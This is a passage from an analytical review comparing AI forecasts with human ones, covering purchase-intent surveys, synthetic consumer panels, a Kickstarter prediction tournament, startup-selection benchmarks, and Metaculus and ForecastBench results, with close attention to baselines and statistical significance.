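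Green and Armstrong also describe an experiment that suggests people exaggerate how much they would pay for a product. In it, 518 people made purchase decisions about chocolate bars. A common survey method, which infers what people would pay from their choices between versions of a product, gave estimates 70% to 180% higher than those from a lottery designed to reveal what they would really pay.

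### Familiar products and new ones

*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997) looked for factors that affect how well purchase intent predicts sales. One such factor is how familiar the product is. According to *New product forecasting*, a section of a forecasting textbook, intent correlates more strongly with behavior for variations on familiar products than for completely new ones.

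Consumers' purchase intentions can help forecast sales of some existing products. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar tested four ways of forecasting from intentions on one set of French car sales data, two sets of US car sales data and one set of data on US wireless phone service. All four methods were more accurate than extending the past sales trend on every data set, and averaging their forecasts gave errors about a third lower than the trend's. However, an earlier study of cars and houses had found that extending the trend was more accurate than using intentions.

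Cars are a favorable case for intention surveys, which Green and Armstrong say work best when the purchase matters to the person, who has planned it, can go through with it and is unlikely to change the plan. Shampoo is a less favorable case because few people plan to buy it months ahead.

In three field studies for his doctoral dissertation, the marketing researcher David Alexander (2008) found that people follow through less often on plans to buy really new products than on plans to buy improved versions of existing ones. The difference grew with time. A company will therefore probably overestimate sales of a new kind of device if it assumes the same follow-through rate as for an improved phone.

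Published correlations between intent and purchases may also be too high, because asking people about a purchase can change what they do. In research that Pierre Chandon summarized for MarketingProfs, the correlation was 58% greater among people who had taken a survey than among similar people who hadn't. For example, a correlation of 0.30 among unsurveyed people would be about 0.47 among surveyed people. Nearly all potential customers are never surveyed, so the lower figure is the relevant one for a sales forecast.

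### Consumers against experts at Quirky

Kornish and Ulrich (2014), in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, tested whether consumers or experts were better at predicting sales from a raw idea, before anyone had designed the product. They used data from Quirky, a company that invited the public to submit ideas for household products. Quirky received more than 100 ideas a week, developed the best ones and sold the resulting products in its online store.

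Bettencourt reports in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* that the study covered 160 of these products. Consumers read the original ideas, without prices, and rated their intent to buy on a five-point scale. Experts in marketing and product development rated the same ideas on a ten-point scale for expected unit sales. None of the raters knew the products.

An idea that consumers rated one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average idea and one that just makes the top sixth) was associated with 51% more sales. If that percentage holds across the range of ratings, an idea one standard deviation above average would sell about 2.3 times as much as an idea one standard deviation below. The relationship was stronger for products that had been on sale longer.

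Bettencourt gives the standard deviation as 0.0841 points on the five-point scale, which seems too small. Individual answers on such scales typically vary by about a point, so the average of 100 answers would be off by about 0.1 points from chance alone. The figure may refer to answers rescaled from 0 to 1, which would make it about a third of a point on the original scale.

The 51% is also an average difference, so it doesn't show how often the panel would pick the better seller of two products. Products with the same rating could still have very different sales.

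The experts did worse than the consumers, though accounts differ on how much worse. Bettencourt writes that the experts' ratings predicted sales well, but less well than the consumers' ratings, and failed to predict other outcomes such as units sold. Laura Kornish told Shari Morwood in an interview, while the study was still under way, that the experts disagreed with each other and their ratings were not predictive. Bettencourt's account is probably more reliable because it describes the published results.

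Kornish told Morwood that there were about 100 consumers for each idea but only seven experts. If individual consumers and experts made equally large random errors, the error in the consumers' average would be only about a quarter of the error in the experts' average. The study therefore shows that a large group of consumers beat a small group of experts, not that a typical consumer knows more than a typical expert.

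However, a company may not need 100 consumers. Kornish and Ulrich found that predictions from as few as 20 were reliable, and 20 consumers are probably cheaper to hire than seven experts. The finding also weakens one argument for replacing consumers with AI, which is that an AI can produce thousands of answers cheaply. The extra answers add little if 20 people are enough.

Kornish and Ulrich also had consumers rate the finished designs. Ratings of the raw ideas predicted purchase intent for the finished designs better than purchase intent predicted sales. It was therefore easier to predict what consumers would say about a product than how it would sell, so researchers who test AI consumers against surveys are testing them on the easier task.

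### How synthetic consumers work

Synthetic consumers are AI models that answer surveys as if they were customers. In the study of 57 personal care surveys described earlier, Maier and colleagues gave an AI model a person's characteristics, such as age and income, showed it the product description and asked how likely it was to buy. They mainly used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old.

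When asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. Letting a model reply in its own words worked better. A program then compared the reply with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and gave more weight to the points whose statements were most similar. This method produced the main result, which was about 90% of the agreement between repeated human surveys.

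An AI can give realistic-looking answers without ranking products well. When Maier and colleagues left out the personal characteristics, Gemini's answers matched the human pattern of 4s and 5s even more closely, but its score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%. A company that checked only whether the answers looked human would have chosen the version that was worse at ranking products.

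The researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the method may therefore do less well on other surveys. They also warn that it probably works only for products that people have discussed widely online.

### What 90% of the ceiling means

The ceiling, as before, is the correlation between two random halves of the human panel. An example with invented numbers shows how an AI reaches 90% of it:

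1. Suppose the products' true average ratings, which a survey of every consumer would give, have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Their variance is 0.2² = 0.04.
2. Individual answers vary by about one point, and each half of the panel has 80 people. Chance will then move a half's average by about 1/√80 = 0.11 points, a variance of 0.0125.
3. The expected correlation between the two halves is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0125), or about 0.76. This is the ceiling.
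4. If the AI's averages have a correlation of 0.69 with one half, the AI has reached 0.69 / 0.76, or about 90% of the ceiling.

If the products were more alike, with true averages that varied by only 0.1 points, the ceiling would fall to 0.44, and an AI could reach 90% of it with a correlation of just 0.40. So the percentage means little without the correlations behind it. The human ratings in this study were close together, with averages around 4.0 and a standard deviation that the paper gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another.

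An AI could also score above 100%. In the numbered example, an AI whose ratings matched the true averages exactly would have a correlation of √0.76, or 0.87, with half a panel, which is about 115% of the ceiling. A score of 100% therefore means that the AI agrees with a human panel as well as a second panel of the same size would, not that its ratings are perfect.

### Matching the panel and predicting sales

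An AI that matches a panel perfectly will also make all of the panel's mistakes. For example, *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End* (Kornish and Jones, 2021) found that people rate ideas more highly when the descriptions are wordier. If wordiness has nothing to do with sales, an AI that ignored it could predict sales better than the panel but would score lower on agreement with the panel.

High agreement with a panel doesn't guarantee accurate sales forecasts either. Suppose a panel's ratings correlate with sales at 0.5, and an AI's ratings correlate with the panel's at 0.9. The AI's correlation with sales could then be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83, depending on whether its differences from the panel make its ratings follow sales less closely or more closely. It would be 0.45 if those differences were unrelated to sales. It would have to equal the panel's 0.5 only if the AI and the panel agreed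 perfectly.

Maier and colleagues couldn't check their AI's ratings against sales because the products were hypothetical. They found that the AI's ratings were more spread out than people's, and lower for unattractive products. They suggest this might help companies tell early ideas apart, but the AI could also be exaggerating differences that buyers wouldn't care about.

### Where synthetic respondents fail

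Tests published in 2026 suggest that synthetic respondents are better at reproducing the answers of a whole population than those of individuals or groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on a US survey of social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. They compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. The models did no better than the table on US attitudes and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on values.

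That matters little for a concept test, which needs only averages. The models' tendency to stereotype is a bigger problem. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one, though all four models are now well behind the best available.

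An AI that stereotypes groups can lead a company to target the wrong customers. Suppose that younger people rate a product 4.1 and older people rate it 4.0, but an AI predicts 4.3 and 3.9. The company might aim its advertising at younger people because the AI shows a gap of 0.4 points, when the real gap is 0.1. Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerated gaps between groups by two to four times, and would have led a team to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. Their questions were about attitudes and values, so the rates for products may differ.

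*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) separates two sources of error. A synthetic panel may contain the wrong mix of customers, such as too many young city dwellers, or it may give the wrong answers for the customers it has. A company can fix the mix by giving some answers more weight, but it needs answers from real people to fix the wrong answers.

Newer AI models have fixed at least one failure of earlier ones. GPT-3.5 overestimated what people would pay for a projector built into a laptop by about three times, but GPT-4o's estimates were similar to people's. In another study, an AI's answers had a correlation of at least 0.90 with those of Americans overall, but only about 0.02 with those of political independents in 2020. A company that checked only the overall figure would have missed the poor match with independents.

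None of these tests shows whether the AI's answers or the human ones are closer to what people will buy.

### Scoring everyone against the same sales

Settling whether AI can replace a consumer panel would require scoring the AI, the panel and a group of experts against the same later sales. Kornish and Ulrich's data already include ideas, sales and both sets of human ratings, so adding an AI would be easy. But Quirky's ideas and sales were public, and a model may have learned from its training data which products sold. It would be safer to use new products and record everyone's ratings before the products launch.

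The test would need many products. If a panel's true correlation with sales was 0.5, an estimate from 57 products would typically be off by about 0.1, and one from 160 products by about 0.06, so a small lead for the AI could easily be luck. The researcher should also report how accuracy changes with the number of raters, since otherwise a panel of 100 consumers would again have an advantage over seven experts.

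As with managers, the panel would look less accurate than it is if it alone chose which products to launch. This would affect the AI's measured accuracy less, because nobody had used its ratings to choose. The company could avoid this bias by also launching some ideas that the AI liked and the panel didn't. Those launches would be especially informative, because sales can't show which forecaster is better when both predict the same thing.

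## AI against managers and investors on new ventures

Researchers have seldom scored AI and people against the same commercial outcome. Csaszar and colleagues did, in a tournament that compared forecasts with the money that new products raised on Kickstarter, a website where the public can fund a product before it exists. The tournament is small, but it is probably the best direct evidence on whether AI predicts which new products will succeed better than managers and investors do.

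### How the tournament worked

The researchers chose 30 US technology projects that were still raising money, including a modular vacuum cleaner, a robot carpet cleaner and an app for finding basketball games. All 30 launched after the AI models' training data ended. The models and people made their forecasts between October 31 and November 2, 2025, and the researchers posted them in a public archive before anyone knew the outcomes.

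GPT-5 condensed each project's page into about 500 words on the product, its users, the team and the risks. The summaries left out names, pictures and the amount raised so far, which made it hard to look a project up.

Nineteen AI models then compared the projects two at a time. For each pair, a model wrote about 300 words of analysis and predicted which project would raise more. It compared every pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favored the project listed first. That made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per model, and the project with the most wins came top of the model's ranking.

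The 346 managers did the same task, but each made only three comparisons. The researchers pooled their answers into one ranking based on about 69 comparisons per project, compared with 58 per project for each model. The three MBA-trained investors each ranked all 30 projects on camera, using printed summaries and no technology.

The last column of the table shows how much a forecaster's five favorites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

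| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Press coverage makes the AI's lead look larger. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, and NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* both report that the best human ranked about 60% of pairs correctly. Parts of the paper do too, but its detailed results give 67%, which is about what a rank correlation of 0.45 would imply.

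The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time (p = 0.063). The researchers count this result as significant because they use a 10% threshold, but it would not be significant at the more common 5% threshold.

### Whether the investor or the managers did better

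The best investor looks like a much stronger forecaster than the managers on rank correlation but much weaker on top-five funding. Rank correlation gives every place in the order the same weight, so swapping the projects that came second and third, which were $290,000 apart, lowers a forecaster's score no more than swapping two that raised $25 and $35.

Top-five funding depends mostly on two projects. A ring for controlling a computer raised $481,926 and the modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684, together 78% of the top five's total. A forecaster who has both among their five favorites therefore scores at least 78%, while one who has only one of them scores at most two-thirds. The managers almost certainly had both and the best investor had one, so a single project explains most of the gap between their scores of 85% and 50%.

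Five projects chosen at random would include both big winners only about 2% of the time, so the managers' result probably wasn't luck. The managers also beat at least nine of the 19 AI models on this measure. For a fund that can back only five of 30 projects, they are the harder human baseline to beat, even though their overall ranking was barely better than random. Csaszar and colleagues also conclude that forecasters with middling correlations can still invest well if they are accurate about the top few projects.

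### How fair the comparison was

Three investors are too few to show how well investors in general would do. The comparison in the headlines is also between the best of 19 models and the best of three investors, both identified only after the results were known. Comparing averages avoids this problem, and the models still lead. Their average rank correlation was 0.51, while the investors' average must lie between 0.18 and 0.31, given the published best and worst scores. Choosing the best model therefore doesn't explain the whole gap.

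A second tournament gives a better idea of how the winning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does on new projects. Csaszar and colleagues ran the models on 26 more Kickstarter projects, and Gemini's rank correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63. A version of GPT-5 reached 0.69. The researchers attribute the lower scores partly to a harder task, since nearly a third of the new projects raised less than $100. The second tournament included no people, so it can't show whether Gemini would still have beaten them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

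The investors also had to use a harder method than the models. The researchers say they had the models compare pairs because ranking many projects at once is "error-prone", but they asked the investors to rank many projects at once. Comparing every pair would have been impractical for one person, though. The managers' survey allowed about 15 minutes for three comparisons, and at that pace all 435 pairs would take 36 hours. An AI's ability to make every comparison is an advantage for a company with many ideas to screen, but it doesn't show that the AI judges any one pair better.

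None of the forecasters could question the founders, search for competitors or see the product, as an investor normally would. The AI-written summaries may also suit AI readers better than human ones, and they leave out the pictures and videos that may have persuaded people to pay. The researchers reply that identical information makes the comparison fair and that anonymous summaries prevent cheating. That is a good defense of the result as a test of judging written descriptions, but the result doesn't show what would happen if the investors could do their usual research.

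The most useful missing information was probably the amount each project had already raised. Three campaigns were due to close during the three days of forecasting, so anyone who looked at their pages would have known almost exactly how they would finish.

### A simple rule for comparison

The tournament compared the forecasters with random ordering but not with a simple rule, such as ranking all physical products above all apps, websites and other software. The paper lists every project and how much it raised, so the rule's score can be calculated. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical products, and the rule's rank correlation is 0.63, compared with 0.45 for the best investor and 0.74 for the best model.

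The second tournament is a fairer test of the rule, because it is easy to find a rule that works once the results are known. The rule scores 0.58 there, compared with 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the AI's success at ranking could therefore come from knowing that apps do badly on Kickstarter, which the managers and at least one of the investors apparently didn't know or didn't use.

The rule is much worse at finding the big winners. It can't distinguish between the 13 physical products in the first tournament, and picking five of them at random would capture about 42% of the top-five funding on average. Eleven of the AI models captured more than 83%. Those models must have used more than the type of product, but it is hard to say how reliable that ability is with only two big winners.

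### What the authors conclude

Csaszar and colleagues say that Kickstarter funding is an incomplete measure of a venture's success and that 30 projects are too few to tell similarly accurate forecasters apart. They limit their claim to evaluating ventures from standardized information. Csaszar told Smelser that AI has not had its "chess moment" in business strategy, and that strategy has no Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to a computer in 1997. One small tournament on one website is weak support for the broader suggestion by NYU Stern, where one of the researchers works, that AI "may already surpass human judgment in core strategic tasks".

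The researchers also warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgment makes an AI's forecasts worse. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's, with equal weight on each, gave a rank correlation of 0.67, below the model's own 0.74. Equal weights are a poor choice when one forecaster is much better. But the published figures imply that even ideal weights would have barely improved on the model alone, because the investor's ranking added little information to the model's. An investor who had met the founders might have added more.

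### Startup tests that use investors' track records

An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), compared an AI's ratings of startup pitches with venture capitalists' ratings instead of with outcomes. The correlation was 0.52. As with synthetic consumers, this agreement doesn't show that the AI or the investors were right.

Most other tests score AI against outcomes, but few ask people to make forecasts. They usually take the human baseline from investors' past results. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) gave nine AI models 9,000 anonymous profiles of US startup founders, listing their education and previous jobs. The models had to pick the founders whose companies would later raise more than $500 million, or be sold or listed on the stock market at a value above that.

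The human baseline is the share of investors' picks that succeeded, which was 5.6% for top venture capital firms and 3.2% for the startup program Y Combinator. Among startups in general, 1.9% succeeded. GPT-4o's picks succeeded 29.1% of the time, but its task was easier because 9% of the founders in the test were successes. The researchers therefore compared each success rate with the overall rate in the group being picked from. GPT-4o did 3.2 times as well as picking at random from the profiles, and the top firms did 2.9 times as well as the market.

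They warn that these multiples may not hold at the real success rate, but the adjustment probably understates the AI's lead. If GPT-4o still picked the same share of successes and the same share of failures in a group with a 1.9% success rate, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed, or 3.9 times the market rate.

The more serious problem is that the investors and the AI weren't choosing from the same startups. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, investors can back only companies that they hear about and that accept their money. A model can also have a high success rate because it picks very few startups. DeepSeek-V3's picks succeeded 59% of the time, but they included only 3% of the successful startups.

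Hindsight may help the models too. They probably couldn't identify many of the founders, since in one test an AI without web access named only 1.3% of a sample of successful founders. But the training data of a model built in the 2020s shows which industries did well in the 2010s, information that investors at the time didn't have.

*Policy Induction* (Mu, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 5.6% baseline and reports that its AI system is 7.1 times as precise. That multiple is hard to interpret unless successes were equally common among the startups that the AI and the firms chose from. *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning* (Bissoto, 2024) compares statistical models with the average investor of similar size. The models' choices put 55% more money into successful startups and 52% less into failing ones. This baseline is closer to a typical professional than to the best firms,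 but people also made these investments under constraints the models didn't face.

### When the human baseline is six investments

Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *DIALECTIC* because they use startups that investors had considered. Their AI system collects facts about a startup, writes arguments for and against investing, and scores them. They tested it on 259 startups from the watchlists of five venture capital funds, using only information from before the funds decided. A quarter of the startups went on to raise a Series A (usually the first large round of venture funding) or a later round.

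The researchers conclude that the system matches the precision of human investors, but the funds invested in only six of the 259 startups. Two of those six succeeded, and six random picks would include at least two successes nearly half the time. The final test used half of the startups, only three of which the funds had backed, so matching the investors there means very little.

The system's own ranking wasn't impressive either. It scored 0.24 on the final test, while a random ranking would score about 0.25. It had done better on the startups used to tune it. The funds' decisions are also a poor record of what their investors predicted, since a fund might not invest in a startup it expects to succeed if the price is too high or another investor makes the deal first.

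### Tests with no human forecasts

Some researchers compare AI with simple formulas and make no claim about people. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, tested an AI system on 142 investments that a UK fund had made at least three years earlier. Given one company that the fund later wrote off and one that it didn't, the system scored the second higher 71% of the time, compared with 64% for a statistical formula using basic facts from the application.

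Even that small lead may come partly from hindsight. The system searched today's web, where successful companies leave more evidence. It found outside support for 64% of the factual categories it checked for the companies that more than doubled in value, against 38% for those the fund wrote off. The fund's staff had also approved all 142 companies, so the test doesn't cover the ones they rejected. Tang and Carson state that they don't claim their system would screen new applications better than analysts.

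In *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026), three AI models did worse than a standard statistical formula at predicting which products on Product Hunt, a website for new launches, would lead to a Series A round within 18 months. The models received only numbers, such as vote and comment counts, with no description of the product. The best model scored 0.034 and the formula scored 0.044, compared with about 0.008 for random ranking. The formula's lead may not be reliable, since it scored only about 0.024 on a separate private test.

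The AI models in the Kickstarter tournament, by contrast, had a description but no numbers on popularity, so the two results are compatible. AI may be good at judging a description but no better than a formula at using a table of numbers.

*YC Bench* (2026) offers an even simpler reference for startups in Y Combinator. Counting each startup's Google mentions before the program's application deadline identified many of those that later had the most customers or revenue. But the researchers had customer or revenue figures for only 11 startups, so the rule needs a larger test.

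### Professionals and AI on web pages

AI doesn't have a clear lead in every direct comparison. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested AI on experiments in which companies showed visitors two versions of a web page to see which led more of them to buy or sign up. The AI predicted the winners of 330 experiments from screenshots. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.14. On the experiments with a statistically clear winner, it scored 0.11, which could have been luck.

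Fifteen experts who tried the same kind of task scored about zero. They agreed fairly often, so their mistakes overlapped and pooling their answers would not have helped much. The AI did slightly better than the experts, but neither was very useful for choosing a page.

Simple accuracy would have hidden this, because the new version of the page won 76% of the experiments with a recorded winner, and someone who always chose it would have looked skilled. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of this kind, which makes the unflattering result more credible.

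### What a larger test would need

The Kickstarter design could show how AI compares with investors if it included more projects and more people. The best model and the rule about physical products differed by roughly 0.1 in rank correlation. Judging by the first tournament, a difference of that size would reach twice its standard error with about 300 projects. The two tournaments covered 56 projects that closed within seven weeks, so collecting 300 would take less than a year.

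Thirty working investors could each rank 30 of the projects, which would give every project three human rankings. Paying them $400 each, as the original tournament paid its three investors, would cost $12,000. Half of the investors could see the full project page and question the founders, to show how much the summaries had limited people's forecasts. The researchers would have to name the AI model in advance and retest the best investors on new projects to check that they hadn't just been lucky.

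Kickstarter can't show whether AI would pick startups better than venture capitalists, because venture investments take many years to succeed or fail. Testing this would require several funds to record forecasts from their partners and an AI for every startup they consider, including the ones they turn down. A startup that one fund rejects can raise money from another, so researchers could still find out who was right, whereas a consumer product that its own company rejects usually never reaches the market.

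## How the comparison group changes the verdict in forecasting tournaments

In the Metaculus Cup, a public contest, people and AI bots forecast the same questions about current events. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots finished 37th of 551 entrants, ahead of about 93% of them. It also ranked 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than 75% of the questions, ahead of only 14 of them, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses.

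The table shows more recent results for six comparison groups. The two rows for each contest use the same AI forecasts. The headlines are invented, but an editor could defend any of them.

| Contest | Comparison group | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 | All entrants | A Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130 | AI beats 97% of forecasters |
| Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 | Entrants who answered over 75% of questions | The same bot came 33rd of 54 | Most regular forecasters beat AI |
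| Pros against bots, summer 2026 | Ten Pros, ranked individually | Four Pros beat every bot | Top humans still beat AI |
| Pros against bots, summer 2026 | Ten Pros as a team | The top ten bots scored −0.26 | AI catches up with top humans |
| ForecastBench, fall 2026 | Median member of the public | Best AI 68.8, public 62.8 | AI forecasts better than people |
| ForecastBench, fall 2026 | Superforecaster median | Best AI 68.8, superforecasters 68.9 | AI still can't beat people |

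### Occasional entrants and regulars in the Metaculus Cup

The bot had the same rank in both counts because everyone who beat it was a regular. The Cup ranks entrants by total points, so people who skip most questions rarely finish near the top. For example, someone who gains 10 points on each of 10 questions gets 100 points, while a bot that gains 3 points on each of 60 questions gets 180. The person ranks lower despite forecasting better on the questions they answered. Beating hundreds of occasional entrants may therefore show only that the bot answered more questions.

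The choice of comparison group can even reverse a trend. Metaculus's bot came 23rd of 539 in the fall 2025 Cup and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, which moved it from the top 4.3% of the field to the top 2.9%. But among regulars it fell from 23rd of 42 to 33rd of 54, which is further below the middle. The field more than doubled between the two Cups, and almost all of the growth came from people who skipped at least a quarter of the questions. The bot also switched from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and luck could account for a difference of a few places.

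These are fairly simple bots that Metaculus runs to compare AI models, and specialized systems have done much better. A press article quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reports that a bot from the company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Cup, the first bot to reach the top ten. In spring 2026, Preseen's bot came third, according to de Neufville, who works with the company, so AI's rank in that contest was third or 33rd depending on which bot one counts.

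On August 20, with the summer 2026 Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, 40 more than the leading human. A single question can erase a lead of that size. In another Metaculus tournament, one bot lost 80 points because of a mistake about units.

Even a final win would be limited evidence of how AI compares with the best human forecasters. Ben Wilson, the Metaculus engineer who runs its comparisons of AI and people, cautioned that the 2025 result came from a Cup with only 60 questions and mostly amateur contestants. De Neufville describes the recent results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

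### Ten Pros against the top ten bots

Metaculus began a stricter test in 2024. Ten Pro forecasters and the bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It then compares the Pros with a team of ten bots, chosen by their results on separate questions that only bots answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky forecasts on the questions used for the comparison.

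The bot team's head-to-head score was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and, in the second quarter of 2025, −20.03. Wilson (2026) reported on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the score had risen to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026.

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened. If the Pros gave it 80%, the bots would have given it about 65%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 79.8%.

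The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is too large to be luck. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) was −28.63 to −11.41 in the second quarter of 2025 and −4.87 to 2.37 in spring 2026. The further move from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be luck (p = 0.784).

The summer score is closer to zero but less precise, so it is weaker evidence of equal accuracy. Its p-value of 0.935 implies an interval of about six points either side of the score. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, puts the bots about one point behind the Pros, with an interval from roughly four points behind to two ahead. Under that interval, when the Pros gave 80% to something that happened, the bots would typically have given it between 77% and 82%. That is close to parity, but either side could have a small lead.

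In Wilson's (2026) spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the Pros outscored the bots, but their lead is weak evidence that they are better forecasters. If the two teams were equally good, the Pros would lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

Counting the questions each side won gives the Pros a much clearer victory. In the spring, they scored better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. If each team were equally likely to win each question, the Pros would do that well less than 1% of the time. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the average scores were close.

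The bots' results also varied by type of question. Metaculus found that they scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions, but 3.47 on 21 questions with numeric answers. One tournament question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, which is closer to a sales forecast than most tournament questions are. Twenty-one questions are too few to tell whether bots really have an advantage on numeric ones.

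### Individual rankings and the pool of all bots

The Pros look stronger in individual rankings. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, although the Pro and bot teams were nearly level. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

Part of the explanation is that averaging helped the bot team, so a company that can use only one bot should not rely on the team's result.

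Like the Cup, the individual ranking adds up points, which penalizes bots that miss questions. One of Preseen's bots answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions and came 15th, but its average of 23.2 points on those it answered was higher than the averages of six of the ten Pros. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot on total points, but at most four would have done so on average score.

That bot's average is very uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35 points, so it may have been lucky. Metaculus uses total points so that a bot can't win by doing well on only a few questions, and it considers the team comparison more rigorous than the individual one. The more forecasters a ranking includes, the more likely it is that luck puts one of them in the wrong place. In the summer, this favored the bots, because there were 274 of them and only ten Pros. Taking the top four places was therefore a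 strong result for the Pros, though nobody knows yet whether the same four would do it again.

Combining all 274 bots scored much worse, at −12.08. If the Pros gave 80% to something that happened, this pool would typically have given it about 71%. Metaculus had already found in the spring that accuracy fell as it added bots beyond the first ten, then leveled off at around 50 bots. The weaker bots evidently added more error than they removed.

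The claim that "AI forecasters are still well behind the Pros" is true of the whole pool of AI forecasters but doubtful for the best ten. The Pros are ten people chosen for their records, so the whole pool isn't a natural match for them. It would be fairer to compare the pool with a crowd of everyone who forecasts on Metaculus, good or bad.

### ForecastBench's questions

Cassi AI's bot finished behind all ten Pros in spring 2026. Yet Cassi's system is also the main example in the claim, from ForecastBench, that AI has caught up with superforecasters.

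Half of ForecastBench's questions are "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms. A program generates the other half, called "dataset" questions, from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. A typical dataset question might be whether a share price will be higher in a month than it is today. Market questions are more varied. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

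Whether AI outranks superforecasters depends on the type of question. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 AI entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions. On market questions, only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above them. Earlier that year, superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment.

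The Institute considers market questions the better test of humanlike forecasting skill in some ways, because many involve unusual events. Dataset questions favor AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are similar, such as the one about Messi and Ronaldo, which a forecaster can answer with a sports database. AI can also do well on market questions by copying the market price, as Dominus showed.

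### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to estimate how much harder or easier the newer questions are. It uses the market's error to do this for market questions, but dataset questions have no market price.

Scores from forecasters who answered both sets can help show which set was harder. In an invented example, superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.10 on the first set and a new AI has 0.12 on the second. An older AI scored 0.14 on the first set and 0.18 on the second. If the older AI was equally good both times, the second set was harder by 0.04. Subtracting that from the new AI's score gives 0.08, so the new AI did better than the superforecasters even though its raw score was worse.

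The comparison's weak point is its assumption that the older AI was equally good both times. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that AI models tend to forecast less accurately as their training data ages. If half of the older AI's decline had come from outdated knowledge, the second set would be only 0.02 harder, and the new AI would tie with the superforecasters at 0.10. The Institute acknowledges that its comparison is an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

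### The July 2026 parity claim

The Institute concluded in July that AI had "likely" reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. It calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed if an AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The result was 41% for Cassi's system (p = 0.41), 16% and 15% for two xAI entries, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. None of these gaps is large enough to rule out equal accuracy.

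But a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two groups are equally accurate. In the Metaculus series, the bots' score of −8.9 in late 2024 wasn't significantly different from zero either (p = 0.079), but the Pros won the next two rounds by about 18 and 20 points.

The claim is most convincing for Cassi, whose score is almost the same as the superforecasters'. A p-value of 0.14 or 0.16 is much weaker support, because chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in six or seven. The Institute notes that many of the intervals overlap substantially, scores may shift as more questions resolve, and the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The claim also came roughly when expected, since extrapolating from progress up to October 2025 had put parity at November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

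ForecastBench is at least a live test, so its results are stronger evidence than most earlier claims of this kind. *AIA Forecaster*, for example, reported a Brier score of 0.108 for its system and 0.111 for superforecasters, but it used ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known. Its developers acknowledge that a small share of the search results may have revealed later information. In Metaculus's live tests in the first half of 2025, the top bots were still far behind the Pros.

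One reader of the report by Bastani and colleagues objected that ForecastBench is unfair to AI because it compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The objection holds for a plain LLM but applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

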